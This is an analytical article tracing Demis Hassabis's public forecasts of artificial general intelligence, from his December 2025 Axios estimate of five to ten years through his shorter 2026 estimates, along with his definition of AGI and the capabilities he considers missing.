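# Demis Hassabis at the Axios AI+ Summit, December 2025: his forecast of AGI in five to ten years and his warnings of catastrophe

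## What Hassabis means by AGI, and his estimates before December 2025

At the Axios AI+ Summit on 4 December 2025, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google's main AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, told Mike Allen of the news site Axios that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was five to ten years away. AGI is, roughly, an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Hassabis thought one or two large research breakthroughs might still be missing, and he called the odds of an AI catastrophe "non-zero". He had been giving dates for AGI in public for years, and they are not entirely consistent with the one he gave that day.

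Hassabis came to AI through games and neuroscience. He played chess from the age of four, programmed the video game Theme Park at 17, and later completed a PhD in cognitive neuroscience at University College London (Bell, 2015, *Will smart machines out-create us?*). He co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its core AI research team and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

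Hassabis's forecasts deserve attention because he saw unreleased systems and research plans that outsiders did not, but he also had a stake in them. Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, points out that only a few technology giants own the computing power that AGI would take, which gives Google leverage over a man who calls AGI his life's work. His interests were mixed, because a near date helps a laboratory attract money and staff, while a forecast that depends on new discoveries favours a laboratory with a record of making them. He was open about the second interest, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman in July 2025 that if the field needed another breakthrough, "I would back us to be the place that does that". He also credited Google's research groups and DeepMind with 80 to 90 percent of the breakthroughs under modern AI (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript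 for Demis Hassabis*).

Hassabis repeatedly refers to large language models, the Transformer and AlphaGo. A large language model, such as Google's Gemini or the models behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that engineers train on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most such models use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a model weigh each part of a text against the other parts in parallel, which makes training on enormous data sets practical. AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. It combined neural networks, which proposed moves and judged positions, with a search through possible continuations. Hassabis cites the Transformer and AlphaGo as examples of how big a "breakthrough" he means when he talks about progress toward AGI.

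### The definition and the invention test

Hassabis defined AGI as "a system that's capable of exhibiting all the cognitive capabilities humans can" in an interview published on 23 January 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (Kantrowitz, 2025). Because the definition requires all of these capabilities, a program that writes excellent code but fails a simple puzzle does not qualify. Hassabis calls this unevenness "jagged intelligence", and he wants an AGI to be consistent across every kind of mental task. In January 2025 he listed reasoning, hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and long-term memory among the abilities that the models still lacked.

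He then added a test that goes well beyond consistency, which is that an AGI should be able to invent its own scientific hypotheses, "not just prove existing ones". He said machines already played Go at champion level, then asked, "But could a system invent Go?" He also asked whether one could have arrived at relativity with the information Einstein had. He thought systems at the time were "still pretty far away" from that kind of creativity.

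In the interview with Perrigo, which TIME published in April 2025, he distinguished more sharply between proving and inventing. He was "pretty sure" that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar award. That would still not satisfy him, because a person had posed the question. He wanted a system that could come up with a set of conjectures as interesting as those.

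In July Hassabis suggested to Fridman how a system could be tested for AGI. One test would give it everything people had written up to 1900 and see whether it produces special and general relativity. Another would ask it to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go. A true AGI would probably manage several such feats in different fields. It would also have to pass tens of thousands of ordinary cognitive tasks, and a few hundred of the world's leading experts would get a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. Fridman objected that experts quickly take new abilities for granted and focus on what a system still can't do, and that people have obvious gaps too. Hassabis agreed that single striking moments of invention would matter, but he kept the broad testing as well.

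Other people define AGI less strictly. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) describes it as AI that matches or surpasses "most" human capabilities. Perrigo suggested to Hassabis that technologists mean a system that does economically valuable work better or cheaper than a person, and Hassabis thought this was a good way to contrast their definition with his own, more scientific one. He complained of "a lot of watering down" of the term and named fundraising as one motive. Executives who give different dates for AGI may therefore be forecasting different events.

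He also told Perrigo that DeepMind's definition had been "really consistent all the way through". The record supports this at least as far back as March 2022, when he said on *DeepMind: The Podcast* that he would look out for a truly original idea, or a new scientific theory that holds up. In 2015 he had described AGI to a lay audience more loosely, as "a general learning system", but he was contrasting it with software built for a single job and may not have meant to set a threshold.

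### From twenty years to five

Hassabis gave most of his forecasts as a number of years from the day he spoke, so comparing them requires converting them to calendar dates. "Five to ten years" on 4 December 2025 means December 2030 to December 2035. A forecaster who repeats the same number of years a year later has postponed the event by a year. Where Hassabis said "within" some period, he gave only a latest date.

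The oldest estimate is 20 years, counted from 2010. That year DeepMind pitched investors on solving intelligence and then using it "to solve everything else", as Hassabis recalled in a conversation that McDowell (2026) wrote up. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2024 that the founders had thought of this as a 20-year project, which would end in 2030, and that it was on track. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* traces the number to a prediction by his co-founder Shane Legg and reports that the assessment has not changed since 2010. Legg said in February 2022 that he had always felt the chance of AGI was about 50-50 somewhere around 2030.

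On 4 November 2015, Hassabis told an audience at the British Museum, "Human-level, general artificial intelligence is many decades away", according to Bell. If "many" means three or more, that puts AGI in 2045 or later, but the twenty-year project was due to end in 2030. He may have been calming people who had heard Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end the human race, since he answered a question about Hawking in similar terms. Or the 2030 date may have been more Legg's than his at the time. Either way, his public statement is hard to reconcile with the claim that his assessment has not changed since 2010.

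Hassabis had shortened his estimate by March 2022, when he told the DeepMind podcast that he "wouldn't be super surprised" to see AGI in the next decade or two. On 2 May 2023, after ChatGPT's release the previous November, he said at a Wall Street Journal festival that AGI could be "just a few years, maybe within a decade away". Bove (2023) reported the remark the next day in *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'*. In February 2024 Dwarkesh Patel told him that Legg's estimate was 2028 and asked for his own. Hassabis declined to give specific numbers because surprises could move the date, but said he would not be surprised to see AGI-like systems "within the next decade".

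Eleven months later he was much more definite. Kantrowitz asked whether AGI was a couple of years off, and Hassabis answered, "I think we're probably three to five years away." This is the shortest numerical range he gave before the summit. It came directly after his list of missing abilities and fits poorly with it, because planning, memory and invention are old research problems and he gave no reason to expect solutions to all of them by 2030.

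At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he spoke to Axios of "relatively short timelines" but gave no figure. His range then lengthened to "Maybe we're five to 10 years out" in the interview with Perrigo published on 27 April. He probably said it in March, because Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI's Endgame*, places their meeting five months after the Nobel announcement. On 20 May, Kantrowitz interviewed him again at Google's developer conference, where Google's co-founder Sergey Brin joined them on stage unannounced. Asked whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030, Brin chose just before and Hassabis just after.

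Steven Levy of WIRED interviewed Hassabis in early June. Windows Central's *Google's DeepMind CEO lists 2 AGI existential risks to society* relays the claim that DeepMind was "dead on track" to reach AGI in the next five to ten years, but omits the 50 percent probability Hassabis had attached to it. The headline of Burleigh (2025), *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*, gives only the low end of the range and presents a 50 percent chance as an unqualified prediction.

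Fridman made a similar mistake in episode *#475* of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released on 23 July 2025, when he said Hassabis had "estimated that we'll have AGI by 2030". Hassabis corrected him, saying his estimate was "sort of 50% chance" within five years, "so by 2030 let's say". That is hard to reconcile with his June answer to WIRED if he meant then that there was a 50 percent chance by 2035. The two answers agree if he meant in June that the chance would reach 50 percent sometime between 2030 and 2035, since 2030 is the start of that range.

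| Date | Occasion | His words or position | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (recalled later) | Founding of DeepMind | "20-year project" | About 2030 |
| 4 Nov 2015 | British Museum lecture | "many decades away" | 2045 or later, if "many" is at least three |
| 15 Mar 2022 | DeepMind podcast | "in the next decade or two" | By March 2032 to March 2042 |
| 2 May 2023 | Wall Street Journal festival | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | By May 2033 |
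| Feb 2024 | Dwarkesh Podcast | "within the next decade" | By February 2034 |
| 23 Jan 2025 | Kantrowitz interview | "probably three to five years" | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit | "relatively short timelines" | None |
| 27 Apr 2025 | TIME | "five to 10 years out" | April 2030 to April 2035 |
| 20 May 2025 | Google I/O | Just after 2030 | 2031 or soon after |
| Early June 2025 | WIRED | 50 percent, five to ten years | June 2030 to June 2035 |
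| 23 July 2025 | Lex Fridman Podcast | "50% chance", "by 2030 let's say" | Even odds by 2030 |

### Wording, definition or opinion

Hassabis's forecast for AGI moved later between January and December 2025. The window he gave in January ends in January 2030. The window he gave at the Axios summit, less than eleven months later, begins in December 2030, so the two do not overlap. The midpoint moved by more than four years, from the start of 2029 to the middle of 2033.

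Much of this difference may be wording. Hassabis told Perrigo that his estimate was "like a probability distribution" and that a shorter wait would not surprise him. If the middle of that distribution stayed near 2030 all year, as the July figure implies, "three to five years" describes its nearer part and "five to ten" its farther part. Which part he mentions could depend on the question, since Kantrowitz had just proposed "a couple years" and Perrigo had asked what kept him up at night. Wording may not explain everything, because "probably" in January puts more than half of the chance before 2030, while "just after 2030" in May suggests a later centre. A shift of about a year in his central estimate would account for both answers, which is far less than the midpoints of the two ranges suggest.

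Hassabis's definition of AGI explains little of the change in his estimates during 2025. He gave the same definition in January and April, with the same test about Einstein. In July he described a longer and stricter test, yet his date was, if anything, nearer than in June. Benzinga's *Why Google's Demis Hassabis Disagrees With Co-Founder Sergey Brin* (2025) quotes him as having "quite a high bar", but he was explaining why he and Brin differed. He already had that high bar in January, so it cannot explain why his own estimate changed. The definition matters more for the older estimates. In May 2023 he spoke of "very capable, very general systems" and in February 2024 of "AGI-like systems", and either phrase could cover a machine that is not capable of inventing relativity.

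The remaining possibility is that he changed his mind. He plainly did between 2015 and 2023, at least in what he was willing to say in public. The evidence for 2025 is mixed, because he did not become more pessimistic about the remaining work as his estimate lengthened. He told Axios in December 2024 that AGI would probably need a couple more big breakthroughs. He repeated this in May 2025, adding that reasoning models, which do extra computation before they answer, might already be part of one. By July he rated it "kind of 50/50" whether the field needed anything new or could reach AGI by scaling up existing methods. If he had become more pessimistic between January and April, one would expect him to point to a new obstacle, but in the TIME interview he neither named one nor mentioned his earlier figure. It is unclear from the interviews whether he had revised his estimate or only rounded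 it differently.

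## The interview of 4 December 2025: five to ten years, and one or two breakthroughs

Mike Allen interviewed Hassabis for about half an hour in San Francisco, at a good moment for Google. In November Google had released Gemini 3, a widely praised model that beat OpenAI's best software on a number of measures. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and Hassabis's main rival, responded with a "code red", which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) describes as an instruction to staff to drop lower-priority work and concentrate on a single goal. Altman sent the memo on 1 December (Goldman, 2025), three days before the interview. Hassabis nevertheless put AGI further away than he had in January.

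The best record of the conversation is Axios's own, a YouTube video and several short written reports. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* quotes the forecast at greatest length. A photo caption in Axios' *"Transformative" AGI is on the horizon, DeepMind's Hassabis says* (2025) mistakenly dates the summit to 4 November. The article itself appeared on 4 December, and the summit roundup by Axios (2025) gives that date too. Two unofficial summaries cover parts of the interview that the news reports leave out. Adak's *The Future According to Demis Hassabis* gives video timestamps for each claim, and TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen* has more on the missing abilities. Both are fairly reliable on the topics he covered but not on his exact words. TeamDay, for example, puts "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs" in quotation marks,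 although Hassabis used a longer, looser sentence that also named AlphaGo.

### The forecast and its condition

The conversation turned to AGI after about 22 minutes. "We're definitely not there now," Hassabis told Allen. He then called it "quite close" and added, "I think we're like 5 to 10 years away". That is close only relative to the length of his own career. He had been working toward AGI at DeepMind for 15 years, so even five more years would add a third to that time.

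Hassabis said AGI would at least require scaling up models like Gemini, which means training larger networks on more data with more computing power, but he doubted that this would be enough. He guessed that it would also take "one or two more big breakthroughs". He meant "a Transformer level or AlphaGo level type of breakthrough", not the steady stream of smaller innovations, which includes improvements to scaling itself.

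He had said roughly the same to Axios a year earlier and to Kantrowitz in May, so by his own count a year of rapid progress had removed at most one item from the list. In July he had given even odds that existing methods would suffice, and he now sounded surer that they would not.

In that month's episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, hosted by the mathematician Hannah Fry, Hassabis said that about half of the laboratory's effort went into scaling and half into innovation, and that he was betting AGI would need both. He denied that progress from scaling had stopped. He said that new models no longer doubled their predecessors' performance on every benchmark, as may have happened three or four years earlier, but that the gains still justified the cost. He also didn't think a shortage of data would stop progress, because models can generate their own training examples in subjects such as coding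 and mathematics, where answers can be checked.

None of this explains where the ten-year limit comes from. A laboratory cannot schedule an idea on the scale of the Transformer as it can the construction of a larger data centre. His two examples give a rough sense of the timing. The Transformer dates from 2017, and ChatGPT brought it to the general public five years later. A comparable discovery in 2026 that took as long to mature would produce AGI in about 2031, near the start of his range. But both of his examples were at least eight years old when he spoke. If the next discovery took another eight years to arrive and five more to mature, AGI would come in the late 2030s, after his range ends. Hassabis could reply that far more money and talent now go into the search, and he did tell Fry that these resources had accelerated progress. His upper limit depends on that acceleration applying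 to discoveries as well as to products.

### What the models lacked

The first thing he found missing was consistency. In the podcast, Hassabis said that AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians, yet still made trivial mistakes on logic problems and could not play a decent game of chess. Some of these failures have simple causes. A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which often contain several letters, so it may miscount the letters in a word because it never receives them one by one. Hassabis thought engineers could fix such faults individually and then see what was left. He was less satisfied with how models used their extra "thinking" time before answering. They did not reliably use it to check their work, and he thought this problem was perhaps 50 percent solved.

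Continual learning looks like a harder problem. Engineers train a model, refine it and release it, and after that its network does not change. A model may use notes from earlier conversations, but it does not learn from its work the way a person gets better at a new job over several months. Hassabis called continual learning a "critical missing piece". In an interview after the summit with Big Technology, Kantrowitz's publication, he put it first among the likely breakthroughs. He also named better memory, and suggested that a model should keep only the important things, as the brain does.

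Long-term planning was on both lists. Hassabis told Fry he wanted to put a search like AlphaGo's on top of language models, so that a system could explore several plans and choose the best. This was easier in Go because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, which are missing when someone plans a research project or a company's next year.

He described invention, which his definition of AGI stresses most, as a further step along the same path. AlphaGo began by learning from human games, while its successor AlphaZero started with only the rules and discovered good play for itself. Hassabis said today's language models resemble AlphaGo because they start from what people have put on the internet. A system that found new knowledge without that starting point would be the equivalent of AlphaZero, and he thought it sensible to build the equivalent of AlphaGo first.

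These gaps all affect agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps. According to Adak, Hassabis said that agents could not yet complete whole tasks reliably. Inconsistency hurts them so much because the chance of an error grows with each step. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one uncorrected error ruins the job, it will finish a 100-step task only about 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. A small gain in consistency can therefore determine whether a person has to supervise an agent constantly or can leave it alone.

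### Gary Marcus's objection

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, spoke at the same summit. "They're not AGI," he said, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He thinks their main use is to let people think about what a world with AGI would be like. He argued that they lack world models, or internal representations of how the world works, and that nobody can make them follow a rule dependably. For example, they hallucinate, presenting false statements as fact, even when a user tells them not to. Marcus thinks such faults are built into the technology.

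Hassabis concedes much of this in his condition. He agreed that the models were not AGI, he doubted that making them bigger would be enough, and he had been working on world models himself. The two men disagree about whether the faults can be repaired. Hassabis told Fry that many hallucinations occur because a model answers when it ought to decline. A language model computes a probability for each next token, but this does not measure confidence in a whole statement. Hassabis thought that models could learn to review a draft answer and report their uncertainty, much as AlphaFold attaches a confidence score to its predictions.

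Marcus's argument is therefore much stronger against someone who expects AGI from scaling alone than against Hassabis. It still casts doubt on his date, because if language models are the wrong foundation, the field may need more than one or two breakthroughs and may then have to redo much of the scaling. In its report on Marcus, Axios also described AGI as a dream "always pushed further into the future" whenever someone asks for a timeline. That fits the ranges Hassabis gave during 2025, but between 2015 and 2023 he had moved his public estimate much closer to the present.

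### What he expected within a year

Hassabis also made predictions for 2026, which are easier to check than his AGI forecast. He expected agents to be "close" to handling complex tasks on their own within a year. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts three major AI trends for 2026* says this is in line with a timeline he gave in May 2024. The word "close" is vague, since people could disagree about whether an agent that completes four tasks in five is close to reliable or useless. The long-term aim was a "universal assistant" that would work across a person's devices, including glasses.

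He expected large gains from multimodal models, which handle images, video and sound as well as text. He thought people underrated how well Gemini already understood video, and gave the example of a scene from *Fight Club* in which a character takes off his ring before a fight. When Hassabis asked what the gesture meant, Gemini interpreted it as a symbol of leaving everyday life behind. TeamDay takes this as proof of conceptual understanding rather than pattern matching. The anecdote can't show that, because people have been writing about *Fight Club* since 1999 and Gemini may have learned the interpretation from text. A home video that nobody had described would be a better test.

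His third expectation concerned world models, here meaning systems that generate an environment a user can move around in. DeepMind's Genie 3 was an early version. Hassabis told Fry that language captures more about the world than he had expected, but that people rarely write down how objects move or what a robot's joints should do. He argued that a system that can generate a realistic world must have understood something about how it works. DeepMind had also placed an agent called SIMA inside worlds that Genie created as SIMA explored them, a setup that could in time provide an almost endless supply of training tasks. But Genie can produce physics that looks right but is wrong, and an agent trained there would learn the errors. DeepMind was building a set of physics tests from game engines to measure these errors.

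Adak reports that Hassabis, a former game designer, also said models were very close to producing commercial-grade games from a single request, and that users would soon make in a few hours what had once taken years.

### China and "radical abundance"

Asked about competition with China, Hassabis said the United States and the West were ahead by months, not years. According to TeamDay, he thought they still led because Chinese laboratories were excellent at catching up but had not yet shown algorithmic innovation beyond the frontier. If AGI requires only scaling, a lead of a few months would mean little, and the outcome would depend largely on chips and electricity. If it requires another breakthrough like the Transformer, the laboratories best at invention have an advantage, and Hassabis believed his own was one of them.

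The best outcome he could imagine was "a kind of radical abundance", in which AI has helped solve humanity's biggest problems. Adak lists cures for all diseases, clean energy and travel to the stars. Hassabis told Fry that one advance could lead to others. If fusion made energy almost free, countries could afford to desalinate seawater nearly everywhere and split it into hydrogen and oxygen for rocket fuel. He thought some early-stage investments in AI might be a bubble, but that the technology would eventually more than justify the total spending.

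### What would prove him wrong

Taken literally, Hassabis's forecast is that AGI will arrive between December 2030 and December 2035. If nobody has built it by 2036, he was too optimistic. He would be just as wrong, but too pessimistic, if somebody built it in 2028, although people would probably remember him as one of those who saw AGI coming.

Hassabis did not say how likely AGI was to arrive within his five-to-ten-year window, so it is unclear how serious an error the forecast would be if AGI arrived in 2028. If he gave the window a 90 percent chance, he gave 2028 less than 10 percent, but if he gave the window 50 percent, an early arrival would be no great surprise. The 50 percent figure fits better with his July estimate of even odds by 2030. The window opens only in December 2030, so if he still believed the July estimate, the window could contain little more than half of the probability.

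Axios presented the December remark alongside the date it had reported in May, around 2030. The two are barely compatible. A person whose best guess is 2030 would normally give a range with 2030 somewhere in the middle, such as three to eight years, but the middle of Hassabis's range is 2033. His own answer in May, just after 2030, falls within the range but near its early end.

He also did not name a test that would settle whether AGI had arrived. Suppose a company releases a system in 2029 that does most office work better than people but has never produced an original scientific theory. Many executives would call it AGI, but Hassabis could reply that it did not meet his stricter definition and that his five-to-ten-year window had not yet begun. The breakthrough condition is even harder to check, because people will count the breakthroughs afterwards and have no rule for deciding which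 advances were as big as the Transformer.

Hassabis abandoned the dates, the most definite part of his forecast, within a year. During 2026 he shortened his estimate to two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Even counted from the end of 2026, three years end in December 2029, a year before the start of the range he gave Allen.

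## How the forecast shortened during 2026

Hassabis repeated the December forecast almost unchanged in January 2026, and in February he lowered only its upper limit. He made a larger change in the spring, returning to a date of about 2030. By October he expected AGI before 2030.

### From Davos to the Wall Street Journal

On 20 January Hassabis shared a stage in Davos with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival laboratory Anthropic. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade and asked whether he stood by it. "I think I'm still on the same kind of timeline," he answered, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

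Amodei's estimate was much shorter. A year earlier he had predicted that a model could match Nobel laureates across many fields by 2026 or 2027, and he still thought this would not be far off. He expected models that were good at coding and AI research to help build their successors, so that each generation would come sooner. Hassabis thought automation was easier to foresee in code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Testing a new chemical compound or a prediction in physics may require an experiment, which takes time however fast the model works. Amodei said he would prefer the slower timeline because he thought it would be better for the world, as Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026) reports.

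Hassabis repeated his longer range in a live podcast at the same meeting. Kantrowitz quotes him in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*: "I think we're five to 10 years away from that." This window runs from January 2031 to January 2036, a month later than the one he had given Allen. heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* added "at the earliest", which turns his estimate into a minimum. Hassabis evidently did not choose every number with care, because later in the podcast, while talking about a possible AI bubble, he wondered whether the timeline was "two years or five years" and said that either was very soon.

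At the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February, Hassabis said AGI was on the horizon, "maybe in the next five to eight years", according to CEOInterviews' *Demis Hassabis on AGI*. This lowered the upper end of his forecast from ten years to eight and left the lower end at five.

In April 2026 Hassabis told the podcaster Harry Stebbings that there was "a very good chance" of AGI "being within the next 5 years", according to the transcript on Versolexis. That period ends in April 2031, so it overlaps the five-to-ten-year window he gave in December by only about four months. When Stebbings asked him whether AGI was now closer than he had thought, Hassabis said "Not really", although he also said that most areas of AI were ahead of where he had expected them to be.

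In May he closed Google's developer conference by saying people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity". Many writers use "singularity" for a point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control, but Hassabis meant the new era he expects AGI to begin. The following week he told Axios that he still broadly expected AGI around 2030 but now saw 2029 as a possibility, and he admitted that his terms had been "a little bit provocative" (Axios' *DeepMind CEO*). His date had hardly moved since July 2025, but he wanted governments and economists to prepare more urgently.

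During the week of the conference he also spoke at Stanford, where he forecast AGI in 2030, "plus or minus a year", according to the transcript McDowell published on 18 June. A Chinese news report, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), gives the Stanford estimate as "three to five years". That is a fair conversion, but it makes it look as if he had changed from one spoken range to another by October, when at Stanford he had given a date.

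He gave his next range, two to five years, to the news site Semafor in June, according to The AI Corner's *Demis Hassabis Says AGI Arrives in 2 to 5 Years*. In a July essay on regulating AI, he wrote that AGI was "probably only a few short years away", a phrase too vague to convert into dates (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind to become its chair and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes a shift from daily management toward AGI strategy and science. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over daily operations and the Gemini models. DeepMind's next flagship model was months late that summer, and two of its best-known researchers had left for OpenAI and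 Anthropic. Hassabis told the staff that AGI was close. His new job may have given him more reason to stress this, but it cannot explain most of the change in his forecast, which had already returned to 2030 by May.

After the change of post, The AI Corner summarised an interview with the computer scientist Wendy Hall in which Hassabis gave AGI roughly even odds by 2030. In October, the Wall Street Journal's magazine named him its technology innovator of the year and published a profile in which he expected AGI in two to three years. "It's soon," he said. "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala calls the exact path disputed because other outlets reported longer ranges from earlier in the year, but Hassabis gave all of those ranges himself.

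| Date in 2026 | Occasion | His words or position | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Jan | Davos panel | "still on the same kind of timeline" | Even odds by 2030 |
| Jan | Davos podcast | "five to 10 years away" | January 2031 to January 2036 |
| Feb | India AI Impact Summit | "maybe in the next five to eight years" | February 2031 to February 2034 |
| Apr | Stebbings podcast | "a very good chance" within five years | By April 2031 |
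| May | Stanford | 2030 "plus or minus a year" | 2029 to 2031 |
| May | Axios interview | Around 2030, 2029 possible | 2029 to about 2030 |
| June | Semafor interview | Two to five years | June 2028 to June 2031 |
| July | Essay on regulation | "only a few short years away" | None |
| Oct | Wall Street Journal profile | Two to three years | October 2028 to October 2029 |

### How far the window moved

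At the Axios summit, Hassabis forecast AGI between December 2030 and December 2035. In October 2026, he forecast it between about October 2028 and October 2029. In under eleven months, the start of the range moved about two years earlier and the end about six, shifting the midpoint from mid-2033 to spring 2029.

Hassabis also narrowed his window from five years to one. This is a bolder change than moving the date earlier, because a one-year window leaves little room for the surprises he used to give as his reason for not naming a year. Most of the change in his forecast after June came from this narrowing. If the Semafor range is right, his earliest date was already June 2028, and by October he had only dropped the later years.

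Hassabis's October 2026 window falls entirely within the one he gave in January 2025, when "three to five years" meant January 2028 to January 2030. The two midpoints are about three months apart. Those two forecasts alone would suggest that he had barely changed his mind in 21 months, and that his estimate had shortened only because time had passed. The December 2025 forecast of five to ten years is out of line with both.

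### Can even odds by 2030 mean five to ten years?

Within a few days in January 2026, Hassabis gave AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and also put it five to ten years away. The two forecasts can be consistent if most of the remaining probability falls in the five years after 2030, but "five to ten years" would then be an odd way to put it, because it leaves out the 50 percent chance that AGI arrives sooner.

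Hassabis's range of five to ten years could leave out most of the probability. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of AGI within five years, and the chance is the same every year, about 13 percent, given that nobody has built it yet. The chance that it arrives in his range is then only 25 percent, because the next five years also have even odds, but only if AGI has not come in the first five. Another 25 percent falls later. A forecast in which the probability rises steeply around 2030 would put more of it in his range.

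He may have been answering two different questions. Minton Beddoes had asked about cognitive abilities. In the podcast, before he gave the longer range, he listed a new theory of physics, a new genre of art on the level of Picasso or Mozart, and "physical intelligence", meaning the control that athletes have over their bodies. He said robotics was still far from that, so a system with all of these abilities would come later than one with only the mental ones. But according to Digital Watch's summary, he counted robotics as part of AGI on the panel too. Nor does this explain why he gave Allen the same range in December without mentioning athletes. Most likely, he expected AGI around 2030 or somewhat later and used "five to ten years" as a cautious round figure.

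### His reasons for the change

Hassabis's main reason was that agents had begun to work. He told Axios in May that his forecast reflected growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. "We can see agents really happening now," he said, and one could imagine how useful they would be in another year. At Stanford he said that agents and their use of tools had become "genuinely useful in people's workflows" that year. He stressed that several things he had thought were further off were arriving together, and that no single result had persuaded him.

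This is a reasonable basis for changing his forecast, since he had named unreliable agents as one of the weaknesses in December. It also fits the timing, since his forecast changed between February and May. But it supports a forecast of useful agents more directly than a forecast of AGI in his sense, because a system can do a programmer's work for days without being able to come up with a new theory of physics.

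He also pointed to what he called "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive and so speed up the development of the next generation of models. He did not think systems were yet improving on their own.

澎湃新闻 offers another reason for the shorter forecast in October: the progress of Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company that Hassabis also runs. Isomorphic had raised $2.1 billion in May and reported that its system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest problems in predicting how drugs bind to proteins. This is weak evidence about AGI, because Isomorphic builds specialised tools, it was still preparing its first human trials, and a funding round reflects investors' expectations.

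### The December conditions a year later

At Davos, Hassabis said that "if you were to push me", he still leaned toward needing one or two breakthroughs. By April he put the chance that something was missing at 50/50. That change alone would bring his date forward. But he had given the same odds in July 2025 before going back to "one or two", so it is hard to tell whether he had learned something or was again describing an open question more hopefully.

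The mathematical results of 2026 went further than most people expected. Hassabis's prediction about the Millennium Prize problems came true on 8 September, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) that about 10,000 agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. A month later, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is central to understanding which problems computers can solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz judged the proof to introduce a completely new construction.

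Such results do not meet Hassabis's standard of invention, because people had posed the questions. In the Davos podcast he said that it "doesn't matter how many Erdős problems you solve", meaning the hundreds of open questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. His objection still applies to the 2026 proofs, but it is narrower than before. If a machine can invent a new construction to answer a question, the remaining gap is in choosing questions, and it is not obvious that this needs a separate breakthrough. He also expected automation to come first in mathematics, so the proofs are poor evidence about chemistry or physics.

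Long agent runs bear more directly on what Hassabis told Allen, that agents would be "close" to handling complex tasks on their own within a year. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. This example supports Hassabis, but it is a favourable case because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. In February, Mathrubhumi's *Hassabis cited opportunities for AI to advance science* reports, he still complained that systems could plan over the short term but not the longer term. By the longer term he meant years, and he gave Kantrowitz the example of a person who studies for four years to have a better job in ten.

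Of the abilities Hassabis considers missing, continual learning has progressed least. In January he said that a method by which a model really changes over time "has not been cracked yet". Google had just released a feature that lets Gemini draw on a user's personal data, which he called baby steps. In April he told Stebbings that nobody had worked out how to add new learning to a system that engineers had spent months training. The brain seems to do this partly in sleep, when it replays the day's memories and fits some of them into what it already knows, and he thought AI might need something similar. In an interview that StationLM's *How to Build the Future* transcribes, he called continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory unsolved. He thought AGI would require all of them but still gave 2030 as his date. Neither Kanchwala nor 澎湃新闻 mentions a solution among the reasons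 for the October forecast. A two-to-three-year estimate therefore seems to assume either that someone will solve the problem very soon or that larger models and better notes will make it unimportant.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best argument for a date as near as 2028 is Amodei's claim that AI will accelerate its own development. Google DeepMind's evidence on this is mixed. In October 2026, the month of the Wall Street Journal profile, the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, and its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes (Decrypt, 2026, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*).

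Hassabis had described a likely cause in April. He told Stebbings that computing power was the biggest bottleneck, partly because researchers have to test each new idea on a fairly large model before they can trust it. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, an agent that writes the code faster only adds to the number waiting to be tested. Amodei made a similar concession at Davos, where he said that AI could not speed up some parts of the loop, such as chip manufacturing and training time.

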